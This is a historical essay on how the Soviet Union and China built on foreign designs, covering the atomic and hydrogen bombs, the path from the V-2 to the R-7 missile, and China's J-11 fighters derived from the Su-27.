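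Kurchatov feared that some of the stolen material had been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. Receiving the same design from two people made this much less likely, because American counter-intelligence would have had to plant two versions that did not conflict. Kurchatov's colleagues still checked the design with many experiments and calculations before deciding to use it. Shamberg reports that the papers were also incomplete, describing the nuclear charge but not how to detonate it.

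The scientists had good reason to be careful. Shamberg repeats a story from veterans of the project that Beria, who ran it, kept a list of the people to reward if the test succeeded, divided into two groups. If it failed, he would have the first group shot and send the second to prison for 25 years. The story is hearsay, but people who had lived through Stalin's purges would have believed it. Copying a bomb that had already worked was the safest choice, as copying the B-29 had been for Tupolev's engineers.

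Beria seems to have wanted an exact match too. Minutes after the test in August 1949, and before calling Stalin, he telephoned a physicist who had watched an American explosion in the Pacific and asked whether this one looked the same.

Only Kurchatov, chief designer Yulii Khariton and a few others on the project knew that they were copying an American design. The rest found out in the 1990s. Khariton admitted in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb had been "a replica of the American".

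### The Smyth Report

The US government published some of the most useful information itself. A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had authorised the report partly to settle what his scientists could say in public. The report left out the bomb's design but described the project's scale and which methods of making the bomb materials had worked.

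Soviet publishers had printed tens of thousands of copies of the Smyth Report in translation by the end of 1945, and project scientists used it as a textbook. The stolen documents were so secret that only a handful of people could read them, but any Soviet engineer could have a copy of the report. Groves thought only the technical details needed guarding, while his critics argued that even a general outline would save a rival time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong.

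But the outline left most of the work to do. Shamberg credits the Smyth Report with the Soviet choice of gaseous diffusion as the main method of separating uranium-235. When the first plant opened in the Urals in 1948, its machines kept breaking down and almost no enriched uranium reached the final stages. German specialists who visited said they could only have dreamed of such a plant in Germany, but they could not help. Beria gave the staff three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning food for prison. The staff got the plant running, but a second plant had to finish enriching the uranium, and no Soviet bomb used enriched uranium until 1951.

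### The search for uranium

The Soviet Union had world-class physicists but almost no uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) explains that the Bolsheviks ended private prospecting after 1917, so scientists had to look for ore themselves and persuade the state to pay. Officials wanted to know what uranium was for, but the scientists needed more of it before they could answer. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tonnes.

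In the spring of 1945 the secret police, who had taken over the mines and staffed them with prisoners, counted 430 tonnes of available ore. This was rock, containing only a little uranium. Miners in the Pamir Mountains were sending it down by donkey and occasionally by camel. Meanwhile, a trust set up by Groves controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo, according to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

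A Soviet team followed the army into Germany and found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from Belgium. Reed and Kramish give the amount as 45 tonnes. That may be the part that went into the first Soviet reactor, which held 45 tonnes of uranium.

After that, the project depended mainly on mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland. Shamberg's figures, in tonnes of uranium, show how much.

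| Year | Soviet Central Asia | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | no figure | 60 |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

The foreign mines supplied at least three-quarters of the total in every year from 1947. The Central Asian ore was so poor that in 1947 workers had to process about 2,700 tonnes of it to get one tonne of uranium. Geologists eventually found much more at home. More than 250 teams searched the country for radioactivity and located 50 deposits containing 84,000 tonnes.

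### From the first reactor to the test

A reactor needs very pure uranium metal and usually very pure graphite. Soviet chemists produced their first ingot of pure uranium in December 1944, but it weighed just over a kilogram and Kurchatov needed about 50 tonnes. Nikolaus Riehl, one of some 300 German specialists in the Soviet Union by 1948, helped develop the industrial process for making the uranium and received the country's highest civilian award. The Moscow factory that made the graphite had to change its methods and replace all its equipment.

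Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor, the F-1, in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It was a research reactor, far too small to make plutonium for a bomb, so the project built a much larger one in the southern Urals, together with a chemical plant to extract the plutonium and a metal works to shape it. About 45,000 people worked on the construction in 1947 and 1948, and Shamberg says most of them were prisoners. According to Reed and Kramish, prisoners who finished their sentences there were given new ones and sent to Siberia so that they could not tell anyone about the site.

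The large reactor started in June 1948 with 150 tonnes of uranium. It broke down repeatedly, and engineers had to shut it for major repairs from January to late March 1949.

The chemical plant was in a worse state. The designers had overestimated how well its process removed impurities by a factor of more than a thousand, and the chemists had to develop a new one with university laboratory equipment. Liya Sokhina, who came straight from university, recalled collecting plutonium dust from the rafters with a broom, without a mask or gloves. Only 40% of the metal survived shaping. In 1949 more than 30% of the chemical plant's workers received between 100 and 400 rads of radiation, compared with an accepted American limit of 5 rads a year in the 1990s.

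Soviet intelligence had contacts inside the corresponding American plants. But Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, told the veterans that it was virtually impossible to steal the details of how workers there processed the fuel and the metal. Soviet chemists had to acquire this process knowledge by making their own mistakes.

They could do so because many of the people in charge were already very good at their work. Their skill was the absorptive capacity that made the stolen papers useful. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside cause. Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had published some of the first calculations of a nuclear chain reaction. Flerov worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb when he noticed that their journals had stopped printing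 articles on the subject. The managers came largely from the arms industry, which had learned during the war to set up factories quickly.

By the end of June 1949 the works had made enough plutonium for one bomb, and the last deliveries arrived in August. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on 29 August, 32 months after Kurchatov had started the F-1 reactor. The Americans had taken 31 months from their first reactor to their first test, so the Soviet Union was no faster even though it had the design from the start. Without the stolen material it would probably have taken longer than the Americans, because it was much poorer and had just lost more than 20 million people in the war.

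### The design that waited until 1951

Khariton's team believed they could build a better bomb than the American one, but they slowed work on their own design to finish the copy. They still began experiments on their design in the spring of 1948, had good evidence by 1949 that it would work, and tested it on 24 September 1951.

Khariton later wrote that the Soviet design weighed nearly half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. Reed and Kramish agree about the power but say that it weighed two-thirds as much. Their figure seems closer, since the American bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and Shamberg mentions a batch of early Soviet bombs, apparently of the new type, that weighed 3 tonnes each. "Twice as powerful" is a slight exaggeration, because the new bomb's explosion was equivalent to about 38,000 tonnes of TNT, compared with about 22,000 for the copy. The new bomb also used much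 less uranium and plutonium, which mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union was short of both.

These comparisons are with an American bomb from 1945. The United States had tested better ones in 1948, so the Soviet designers had improved on the original without overtaking the United States. They had also studied the American design for several years before they finished their own. Still, they had clearly gone beyond reproducing it. The first three copies from a new weapons factory were already obsolete when Khariton accepted them in December 1951.

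The delay was probably worth it. In August 1949 the Soviet Union had little more plutonium than it needed for one bomb. If an untried design had failed, the project would have lost months of production, and its leaders might have been executed.

### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from none to about three years. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, because it already had strong physicists, chemists and engineers. This is an informed guess, since nobody can rerun the project without Fuchs's information. The Soviet design tested in 1951 supports the earlier date. Khariton's team slowed work on its own design to copy the American one, but it also learned from the copying.

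Participants gave lower figures. Flerov told an interviewer that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He pointed out that Soviet scientists still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. Shamberg cites several publications estimating that the American design saved a year.

Scientists had reason to prefer a low number. After the Soviet collapse, two former intelligence officers, Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, claimed most of the credit for the spies, and *The Khariton version*, by Khariton and Smirnov, defended the physicists in reply. Barkovsky's opinion is more persuasive because he was a spy himself, yet he credited Soviet scientists with solving the scientific problems and thought that intelligence had only sped up the first test. Most of the other veterans are poor witnesses on this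 question because, as Reed and Kramish note, they could not have known which of their superiors' clever guesses came from Los Alamos.

Gordin took the most sceptical view, arguing in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that the Soviets had to check the stolen data so thoroughly that they may not have saved any time, though they "surely saved much uncertainty". The claim about time is hard to accept, because checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one. But the reduced uncertainty was important, because Stalin could commit huge resources to plutonium knowing that a bomb made from it would work.

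All these estimates depend on what was holding the project up, because a faster design could bring the test forward only if the plutonium was ready. According to Shamberg, the designers had solved their last problems by January 1949 and then tested the components until August. The plutonium was also not ready until that summer. If Fuchs had delivered the design a year earlier, the test would probably still have had to wait for the plutonium.

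A shortage of uranium ore is the main reason the plutonium took so long. Gordin concludes that this shortage and weak heavy industry slowed the project most, since Soviet scientists had started on the physics in the middle of the war. Reed and Kramish report that the uranium found in Germany saved perhaps a year. If so, the captured stockpile saved about as much time as Shamberg estimates for the most important secret of the Manhattan Project. The Eastern European mines mattered too, because at the rates in the table, the Central Asian mines alone would have needed until about August 1948 to produce the 150 tonnes of uranium for the large reactor, which started that June. Factories would still have had to refine that uranium, and little would have been left for the reactor's next load.

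The spies may have helped most by enabling Kurchatov to make better use of scarce ore. In early 1943 they sent detailed information on plutonium, and he soon made it his main route to a bomb. With so little good ore, this was quicker than separating uranium-235, as the troubles at the diffusion plant later showed. Without their information, the Smyth Report would have led him to plutonium in August 1945. He therefore gained more than two years, but for most of that time his laboratory was too small to make full use of them. It had 74 employees in April 1944.

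American forecasters had disagreed about how long these obstacles would delay the Soviets. Groves, who knew about the ore, told senators in late 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years. Several physicists, most of whom did not know about the ore, said five or six. Gordin thinks Groves was right about what would slow the project down but did not account for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first.

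### The hydrogen bomb

Soviet physicists had much less to copy when they turned to the hydrogen bomb, which gets part of its energy from joining light atoms. The idea was public by October 1945, when the London Times reported a physicist's claim that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan was now possible (Physics Today, 1996). Fuchs passed on what he knew of the American work before he left Los Alamos in 1946.

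That information was misleading, because the approach the Americans were then considering did not work. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote that a Soviet programme based on it "must have led to the same failure" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). However, Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the H-bomb story*, quotes Bethe as having no doubt that Fuchs had greatly helped with the first atomic bomb.

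Zeldovich's group spent years on a design of this kind, called the Tube. Atomic Archive's *The Soviets' Two-Stage Thermonuclear Bomb* links it to what spies had reported about the American work, and says the Soviets had judged it a dead end by 1953. Shamberg puts the decision to stop in 1954. In this case, the stolen information may well have slowed the Soviet Union down.

In 1948 Andrei Sakharov, a 27-year-old junior researcher, proposed a different design called the Layer Cake. His colleague Vitaly Ginzburg suggested a better fuel for it. The bomb exploded on 12 August 1953 with a force of about 400,000 tonnes of TNT, some 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. It was small enough for an aircraft to carry, whereas the device the Americans had set off the previous November was 25 times as powerful but as big as a two-storey house.

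American experts have long denied that the Layer Cake was a true hydrogen bomb. A panel led by Bethe studied the fallout in 1953 and disputed the label, according to History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*. Reed and Kramish attribute only 15–20% of the bomb's energy to fusion. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, accept that the distinction has a technical basis but think national pride also influenced it. The label matters little for judging Soviet ability, because Sakharov's group had produced a powerful, usable weapon unlike anything the United States had tested.

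The next bomb is harder to judge. On 22 November 1955 a Soviet aircraft dropped one with the force of 1.6 million tonnes of TNT. It relied on what Sakharov called the Third Idea, which closely resembled a discovery Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had made in the United States in 1951. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how several Soviet physicists could have hit on the idea at once, three years later, if it was as brilliant and unlikely as Bethe said. The blog post *Sakharov's third idea* (2012) quotes the magazine's summary of the evidence from the crucial period: three fragments of oral history and no documents. In one of these, Sakharov's close associate Yury Romanov dates the idea to the spring of 1954.

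In a 2008 book, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed that a spy at Los Alamos had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Soviet participants have denied any foreign help, but secrecy within the program limits how much their denials can show. Shamberg tells of a manager at the Soviet weapons laboratory who leaned on the 1953 bomb just before its test and complained that nobody had told him about the hydrogen bomb the prime minister had just announced, which he thought another team had built.

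Soviet physicists may not have needed a spy. The United States tested several very large hydrogen bombs in the Pacific in the spring of 1954, so they knew that a much better method than the Tube existed. They may also have learned something from the fallout, as Bethe's panel had from Soviet fallout. Sakharov and his colleagues had by then spent six years on the problem, and it seems quite possible that they found the answer themselves once they were sure there was one. If they did receive a hint, they still had to turn it into a working bomb, and nobody has shown that they had an American design to follow.

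## From the captured V-2 to the Soviet-designed R-7

The German V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. Its engine burned for about a minute, and the missile then coasted in an arc to a target up to 300 kilometres away. The Soviet Union put a copy into service in 1950. In 1957 the same engineers flew the R-7, the first missile able to reach another continent, which they had designed without a foreign original to copy.

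### What the Soviets found in Germany

Soviet engineers first saw pieces of a V-2 in August 1944, at a German test site near Dębica in Poland. Churchill had asked Stalin to let British experts inspect the site, and Stalin sent his own people in a week ahead of them. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) describes how a small group in Moscow spread the wreckage across a conference room. Within two months, the group had worked out the missile's layout and calculated its trajectories. The V-2's engine produced 27 tonnes of thrust, compared with 1.5 tonnes for the best Soviet rocket engine.

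The aviation minister asked Tupolev and other leading aircraft designers whether such missiles were worth pursuing. None of them thought so, and he dissolved the group that November.

In the early 1930s Soviet rocketry was roughly level with Germany's, but Stalin's police then arrested many of the people working on it, including Sergei Korolev, who later led the missile programme, and Valentin Glushko, its main engine designer. A Soviet air force officer who surveyed the German sites in 1945 thought his country's engineers were as good as the Germans at theory but "miles behind" in turning it into hardware.

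The Americans reached the best of the German programme first. Wernher von Braun, its technical head, surrendered to them with about 500 colleagues and thirteen years of documents. American troops also took parts for at least 100 missiles from the underground factory near Nordhausen, where the SS had worked thousands of concentration camp prisoners to death.

The Soviet teams had to work with what remained. At Peenemünde, the German research centre on the Baltic, they searched through piles of rubbish. At Nordhausen they found missiles in various stages of assembly. They did much better at Lehesten, where the Germans had tested engines. The site had usable test stands, 15 undamaged railway cars of equipment, and an underground store of more than 50 new combustion chambers that had passed their tests. Vasily Mishin, a young engineer, went to Prague to look for a missing trainload of drawings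 and eventually found it.

Most of the Germans who had stayed behind knew more about the workshops than about the missile's design. The most valuable recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, a former assistant to the head of the guidance laboratory at Peenemünde. He crossed over from the American zone in September 1945, mainly because he did not want to leave Germany.

### Rebuilding the V-2 and moving it east

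The Soviets began by restarting V-2 production in Germany, because the test stands, tools and technicians were already there and only people who had built the missile could fill the gaps in its drawings. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, Gröttrup supervised hundreds of Germans, who spent most of their time redrawing the whole missile and restarting the production line. Scores of companies had supplied the missile's parts, and many were now in the western zones. Gröttrup's staff traded them food, tobacco and alcohol for components.

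In March 1946 the Soviet command combined these scattered workshops into the Institute Nordhausen. Boris Chertok recalls in his memoirs, *Rockets and People*, that Korolev became its deputy head and chief designer. Chertok, a guidance engineer, had run the earlier institute for control systems, and he worked with Korolev for the next two decades.

By then Moscow had reasons to move the work out of Germany. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a reference site on Soviet rocketry, the work was exposed to Western intelligence and was reviving the German arms industry, which the Allies had agreed to dismantle, and the other Allies might have demanded inspections. On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a decree ordering all missile work moved to the Soviet Union by the end of the year, but the Soviets did not tell the Germans.

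On the night of 21 October, Gröttrup and his senior colleagues were at a party after a technical meeting. At four in the morning, while they were still there, Soviet troops began rounding up German specialists and their families. Each specialist received a paper announcing five years' work in the Soviet Union. Siddiqi counts 152 rocket specialists, 495 people including their families.

Their new employer was NII-88, a research institute in an old artillery factory outside Moscow. Its roofs leaked, and one engineer remembered that the workshops were colder than the air outside. A total of 1,832 people left during 1946.

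The decree divided work on the missile among several ministries, with engines going to the aviation industry, gyroscopes to shipbuilding and propellants to the chemical industry. Korolev formed an informal council of the six chief designers responsible for the main parts. They could settle technical questions directly instead of sending them up through their ministries. Tupolev, by contrast, had relied on one accountable official in each ministry.

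### The R-1

Before building their own copy, the engineers fired eleven of the German missiles in October and November 1947 at Kapustin Yar, a new range near Stalingrad. Five reached their targets.

The first missile came down 30 kilometres to the left of its target. The second veered off into the clouds and landed about 180 kilometres from its target. Somebody joked over the loudspeakers that it had fallen near Saratov, a large city. Ivan Serov, a senior secret police official on the test commission, was not amused and ordered an investigation. Two of the Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, found that vibration was disturbing the signal from a gyroscope, and they fixed the problem with an electrical filter.

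The copy, called the R-1, had the V-2's engine, propellants and general shape. It was 14.65 metres long and weighed 13.5 tonnes, of which 9.2 were alcohol and liquid oxygen. Korolev's engineers redesigned the tail and the instrument compartment and adapted the guidance system to Soviet production methods. Korolev warned the government that making the missile involved more than replacing German materials with Soviet ones.

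Even matching the V-2's materials was difficult. In the second volume of his memoirs, Chertok (2006) compared the materials the Germans had used with those Soviet industry could supply in 1947.

| Material | Types in the V-2 | Types Soviet industry could match |
|---|---|---|
| Steels | 86 | 32 |
| Non-ferrous metals | 59 | 21 |
| Rubber, seals, insulation, plastics and other non-metals | 87 | 48 |

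Soviet industry could match fewer than half of the V-2's materials. The non-metals gave the most trouble, although they were the cheapest parts of the missile. Liquid oxygen is at about -183°C, which is cold enough to make ordinary rubber brittle, and a leaking seal can destroy a rocket. The engineers also could not simply choose the nearest Soviet steel for each part, because a steel that was equally strong might be harder to weld.

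According to a review of Chertok's book on the website Fourmilab, copying foreign technology may be harder than developing it from scratch. This is true of the materials, because a designer working from scratch would have chosen ones that Soviet factories already made. But he would also have had to design an engine with 27 tonnes of thrust, when nobody in the Soviet Union had built one with even a tenth of that.

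The R-1 did badly in its first tests. The first one to fly, in September 1948, veered off course soon after launch. Engines repeatedly shut down during ignition, leaving the missile on the pad while engineers looked for the fault. The first success came on 10 October, and nine missiles flew that autumn. Chertok recalled a general complaining that each rocket used four tonnes of alcohol and would not even hit a town, when his division could have taken any town if it had been given the alcohol instead.

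Results were much better in 1949, when most of a second series of 20 missiles reached the target area. The R-1 entered service in November 1950, six years after Germany began firing V-2s at London and Paris.

### Whether an outdated missile was worth copying

The general had a point. The R-1 carried about 800 kilograms of explosive 270 kilometres and could miss its target by five kilometres, so it could hit a city but not a particular bridge or airfield. It could not carry an atomic bomb.

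Even in Germany, Korolev thought duplicating the V-2 was a waste of time. In early 1946, Mishin and another engineer had begun sketching a version with twice the range, and in January 1947 Korolev asked permission to start on it at once. The government refused and told him to build the R-1 first.

The argument for the R-1 was that Soviet industry needed practice. No Soviet factory had built a large liquid-fuelled missile, and no Soviet soldiers had fuelled and fired one. The army formed a special brigade in August 1946 to learn how, starting with the captured missiles in Germany. Engineers at NII-88 were still searching their own belongings for springs and screws. With a known design, they could assume that a failure came from a bad part or a mistake in assembly, whereas with a new missile they would also have had to suspect the design.

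Korolev's alternative of going straight to the longer-range R-2 might have saved less time than he hoped. The R-2 used the same propellants as the R-1 and a more powerful version of the same engine, so its builders would still have had to find most of the same materials. It also had the same diameter, 1.65 metres, which presumably let factories reuse some tooling. The R-2 entered service only a year after the R-1. Skipping the copy might have brought it forward by about that much, but with a greater risk of long delays.

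The United States never put a copy of the V-2 into service. It had von Braun's team and enough parts to launch 25 missiles in 1946, which it used mainly for research. Fourmilab points out that the Soviets' poor haul forced them to train their own people instead of relying on a German team. This was hardly an advantage in 1947, but it meant far more Soviet engineers had worked through every part of a missile.

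### Making the V-2 fly further

A rocket's top speed depends on how fast its exhaust leaves the engine and on how much lighter it becomes as it burns its propellant. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the rule is:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full weight ÷ empty weight)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The R-1 weighed 13.5 tonnes fully fuelled and 4.3 tonnes empty, a ratio of about three. Its exhaust speed was around 2 kilometres a second, so the rule gives a rocket speed of about 2.3 kilometres a second. Gravity and air resistance reduced this to about 1.5. At short ranges, range grows roughly with the square of the speed, so doubling it takes about 40% more speed.

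Korolev's engineers made the R-2 lighter than the V-2 relative to the propellant it carried. The whole V-2 had to survive reentry, which required a strong, insulated body. The R-2's warhead separated after the engine stopped, so the rest of the missile could break up harmlessly. The V-2 also carried its tanks inside a separate outer shell, whereas the wall of the R-2's alcohol tank served as the missile's outer skin. The engineers did not yet use this design for the oxygen tank because they were unsure how it would behave in flight.

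The R-2 therefore weighed only about half a tonne more than the R-1 when empty but could carry far more propellant. Fully loaded, it weighed about 19.6 tonnes. Siddiqi gives 15.5, but a rocket that light could not have carried enough propellant to double the range. Glushko raised the engine's thrust to 35 tonnes by using stronger alcohol and a higher pressure in the combustion chamber.

The R-5, which first flew in 1953, took the same ideas further. Both tanks now formed part of the outer skin, and Glushko pushed the engine to 44 tonnes of thrust. This was close to the limit for an engine descended from the V-2's, because Glushko had removed most of the water in the German fuel, and that water helped to keep the chamber from melting. The R-5 was still 1.65 metres wide but six metres longer than the R-1.

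A later version, the R-5M, was the first Soviet missile to carry a nuclear warhead. Engineers duplicated parts of its control system so that a single fault would not send the warhead off course. In February 1956, an R-5M carried a live atomic warhead from Kapustin Yar to a test area in Kazakhstan, where the warhead exploded.

| Missile | In service | Range | Approximate warhead weight | Full weight | Thrust at launch |
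|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | 1950 | 270 km | 0.8 tonnes | 13.5 tonnes | 27 tonnes |
| R-2 | 1951 | 600 km | 1 tonne | 19.6 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
| R-5M | 1956 | 1,200 km | 1.3 tonnes | 29 tonnes | 44 tonnes |
| R-7 | 1959 | 8,000 km | 5.4 tonnes | 280 tonnes | about 400 tonnes |

### The R-7

The R-7 had to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. Sakharov later recalled that the government based the warhead's weight on a rough note he had written about a bomb that nobody ever built. This gave Korolev a much heavier load than he had planned for.

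Stretching the V-2 again would not have worked. To fly 8,000 kilometres, a warhead has to reach nearly 7 kilometres per second, and the rocket needs enough fuel for about 8 because gravity and air resistance slow it down. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives an average exhaust speed of about 2.9 kilometres per second. By the rule above, a single rocket would have to weigh 16 times as much full as empty. Its tanks, engines and warhead together could make up only 6% of its launch weight, and no one could build a rocket that light.

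The R-7 shed weight by dropping empty tanks and engines on the way up. Designers usually do this by stacking one rocket on top of another, but the upper engine then has to start high above the ground. Soviet engineers had little experience with that and did not want to depend on it. They placed four boosters around a central core and lit all five on the launch pad, where they could stop the launch if one failed to start. The boosters fell away after about two minutes, and the core burned for about three more. The disadvantage was that the core had already used much of its propellant by the time the boosters fell away.

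Mikhail Tikhonravov, who had designed the first Soviet liquid-fuelled rocket in the 1930s, had been studying such clusters since the late 1940s.

The engines were also new. Glushko had tried to build a single large kerosene engine with 120 tonnes of thrust for an earlier missile, the R-3, and had failed. In a large chamber, the burning gas can set up pressure waves that grow until they destroy the engine in a fraction of a second. So he gave each R-7 engine four small chambers fed by one set of pumps. Each chamber produced less thrust than the V-2's, but at about four times the pressure. A chamber built like the German one would have burned through or burst, so the new chambers had a thin copper inner wall braced at many points against a stronger outer one.

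The V-2 steered mainly with four graphite vanes in its exhaust. They slowed the exhaust slightly and wore away, which was acceptable for one minute of powered flight. The R-7's core had to run for five minutes. Korolev's bureau replaced the vanes with twelve small engines that swivelled to steer the missile. Those on the core could also keep running briefly after the main engine stopped, to bring the missile to exactly the right speed, because at a range of 8,000 kilometres an error of one metre a second moves the point of impact by about four kilometres.

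An engineer could have measured every part of a V-2 without finding the R-7's new design features. The V-2 had one stage, one combustion chamber and steering vanes that lasted a minute, all sensible choices for its range. But working with it had given Soviet engineers the experience with pumps, gyroscopes, liquid oxygen and test flights that they needed for the R-7.

The first R-7 flew on 15 May 1957. A fire tore one of its boosters loose after about a minute and a half, and the missile broke up. Another spun out of control in July. On 21 August one flew the full distance to Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, although its dummy warhead disintegrated on the way down. Six weeks later an R-7 launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

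The R-7 was a poor weapon because it took hours to prepare, and the Soviet Union built only a few launch sites for it. But it was an excellent space rocket, and its descendants still carry crews into orbit.

### What the German specialists contributed

The Germans helped most in the first two years. They filled gaps in the drawings, restarted production at Nordhausen and corrected the guidance fault in 1947. The Soviet government valued them enough to pay those with doctorates 6,000 rubles a month, while Mishin, Korolev's deputy, earned 2,500.

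The Germans' contribution to the R-2 is harder to judge. Mishin had started on it in early 1946, but that summer the Soviets also asked Gröttrup's group for improvements to the V-2. The Germans made about 150 suggestions, many of them dating from the war, and the Soviets accepted half. In 1947 Gröttrup proposed his own missile, the G-1, which, like the R-2, had a separating warhead. Both teams knew the V-2's weaknesses, so they could easily have reached the same solutions independently.

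Korolev opposed the G-1. It competed with the R-2 and took some of his engineers away to help with its calculations. The government praised the design at the end of 1948 but never built it.

By then most of the Germans were living on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake about 240 kilometres north-west of Moscow. For security reasons, they were not allowed to see Soviet designs, and none of them attended the R-1 tests in 1948, so they could not find out which of their ideas worked. In 1949 the armaments minister asked them for a missile that could carry three tonnes for 3,000 kilometres, and they designed the G-4, a finless cone steered by swivelling its engine. The American historian Walter McDougall called it the most advanced rocket design of its time. The G-4 was never built either. By 1951 the Germans were spending much of their time gardening and playing sports, and the last of them went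 home in 1953.

Olaf Przybilski, a German historian, thinks the German engineers had a large influence on later Soviet rockets and points to similarities with their studies. His case is stronger for the engines than for the missiles. A team of 23 Germans worked at Glushko's bureau until 1950, while the bureau was trying to get more thrust from the V-2's engine. The R-7's tapering boosters look a little like the G-4, and Korolev visited the island in 1949 to question the G-4's designers. But a similar shape is weak evidence, and the R-7's cluster design, small combustion chambers and separate steering engines came from elsewhere.

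Chertok took the opposite view, writing that the R-7 was free of the "birthmarks" of German technology. This is not quite true, because the R-7's pumps ran on steam from hydrogen peroxide, as the V-2's had. Chertok admitted that memoirs like his favour the work their authors were involved in, and he had good reason to stress his own side's work. Still, the dates support his main point, since the government approved the R-7 in 1954, after Gröttrup had left.

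Siddiqi takes a position between the two. He considers the Germans essential at the start but marginal after 1947, when secrecy and the ambitions of some Soviet designers shut them out. He cites a CIA report which concluded that the Germans had saved the Soviet programme a good deal of time, but that it could eventually have done the work without them. This seems right for the R-1, while Soviet engineers developed the R-7 largely on their own.

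## China's fighters from the licensed Su-27 to the J-11B and J-15

In 1991 China ordered its first modern fighter, the Su-27, from the Soviet Union. It turned to the Soviets because the United States and western Europe had stopped most arms sales to China after the Tiananmen massacre of June 1989. The Su-27 was a large twin-engined fighter that had entered Soviet service in 1985 and had much the same role as the American F-15. Over the next three decades the Shenyang Aircraft Corporation, in north-eastern China, assembled Su-27s under licence, then built its own version without permission, and finally developed aircraft that Russia had never offered for sale. Shenyang could make nearly all of the fighter years before China could make a reliable engine for it.

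### The purchase and the licence

Most Chinese fighters of the time were versions of Soviet designs from the 1950s. According to *China's Quest for Advanced Military Aviation Technologies* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011), the Chinese version of the MiG-21 first flew in 1966 but was not approved for series production until 1979, partly because the Soviet Union had ended its help before handing over all the documents.

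The first 12 Su-27s arrived in China in 1992 and another 24 in 1995 and 1996. Russia was so short of money after the Soviet collapse that it accepted poor-quality barter goods as part of the payment. China made no parts of these aircraft, but its pilots and mechanics learned to operate them.

In 1996 Shenyang signed a licence to build 200 more, which China called the J-11. Saunders and Wiseman put the price at $2.7 billion, while Lewis (2014), in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, puts it at $2.5 billion. Shenyang could make the airframe, but it had to buy the engines, radar and avionics (the aircraft's electronics) from Russia, and it could not export the finished aircraft. Mikhail Simonov, the head of the Sukhoi design bureau, negotiated the deal without Moscow's approval, then presented it to President Yeltsin's government, which wanted good relations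 with China and could hardly back out.

Andreas Rupprecht, who writes books on Chinese military aircraft, said in Hush-Kit's *What we know about Chinese Flankers* (2022) that the contract specified an exact copy of the export model. ("Flanker" is the NATO name for the Su-27 and its relatives.) Russia presumably forbade changes so that China would have to keep buying Russian parts, whereas Stalin had forbidden changes to the Tu-4 to save time.

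Shenyang received the manufacturing documents in 1997, along with kits of finished parts. It assembled the first two aircraft so badly that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. It completed only five in the first three years, then another 20 or so by 2003. As the factory learned to make airframe parts, the Russian plant supplied fewer parts in each kit. By 2002 Shenyang was building the J-11 to a high standard.

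By late 2004 Russia had delivered 105 kits and Shenyang had turned 95 of them into aircraft. If the earlier counts were right, Shenyang built about 70 of those aircraft in less than two years, so the earlier counts are probably too low. Either way, Shenyang got far more practice from the kits than the Xian engine factory had from its ten British Speys.

### The J-11B

Russia cancelled the other 95 kits after discovering that Shenyang was developing its own version, the J-11B, with a Chinese radar and avionics. China said that the remaining Su-27s would no longer meet its air force's needs. Saunders and Wiseman call this an interesting claim from a country that still flew large numbers of older J-8s. But an air force can keep old aircraft in service without wanting to buy more, and Russia had resisted Chinese requests for better electronics.

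Shenyang took four years to produce three J-11B prototypes, and the aircraft entered service in 2007 or 2008. It carried Chinese missiles and used more composite materials than the Su-27. Sources in the Chinese defence industry said that about 90% of its parts and subsystems were Chinese designs, including the radar, hydraulics, brakes, and the pilot's oxygen system. The main exception was the engine.

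The 90% figure comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Saunders and Wiseman point out that from 2008 Russian police repeatedly arrested Chinese citizens for trying to smuggle Su-27 parts across the border, which might mean Shenyang could not make those parts. But the parts could also have been spares for the Su-27s China had bought from Russia, so the arrests are weak evidence about the J-11B.

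Shenyang's engineers had a much easier task in one respect than Tupolev's, whose suppliers had to reproduce everything in the B-29 at once. Shenyang was already producing complete J-11s, so its engineers could replace one Russian system at a time and compare the new one with the old in flight.

Cheung and colleagues describe how Russia demanded that China stop copying and guarantee not to do it again. China replied that the J-11B was a new aircraft, with better avionics and weapons. Russia then refused any substantial new military aviation deal from 2006 until at least 2011. The two governments settled their differences soon afterwards, and Lewis reports that Russia agreed to resume sales of advanced weapons in 2013. China later bought 24 Su-35s, the newest Russian version of the fighter. That is a small number for an air force with hundreds of Flankers, so China may have wanted them partly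 to study.

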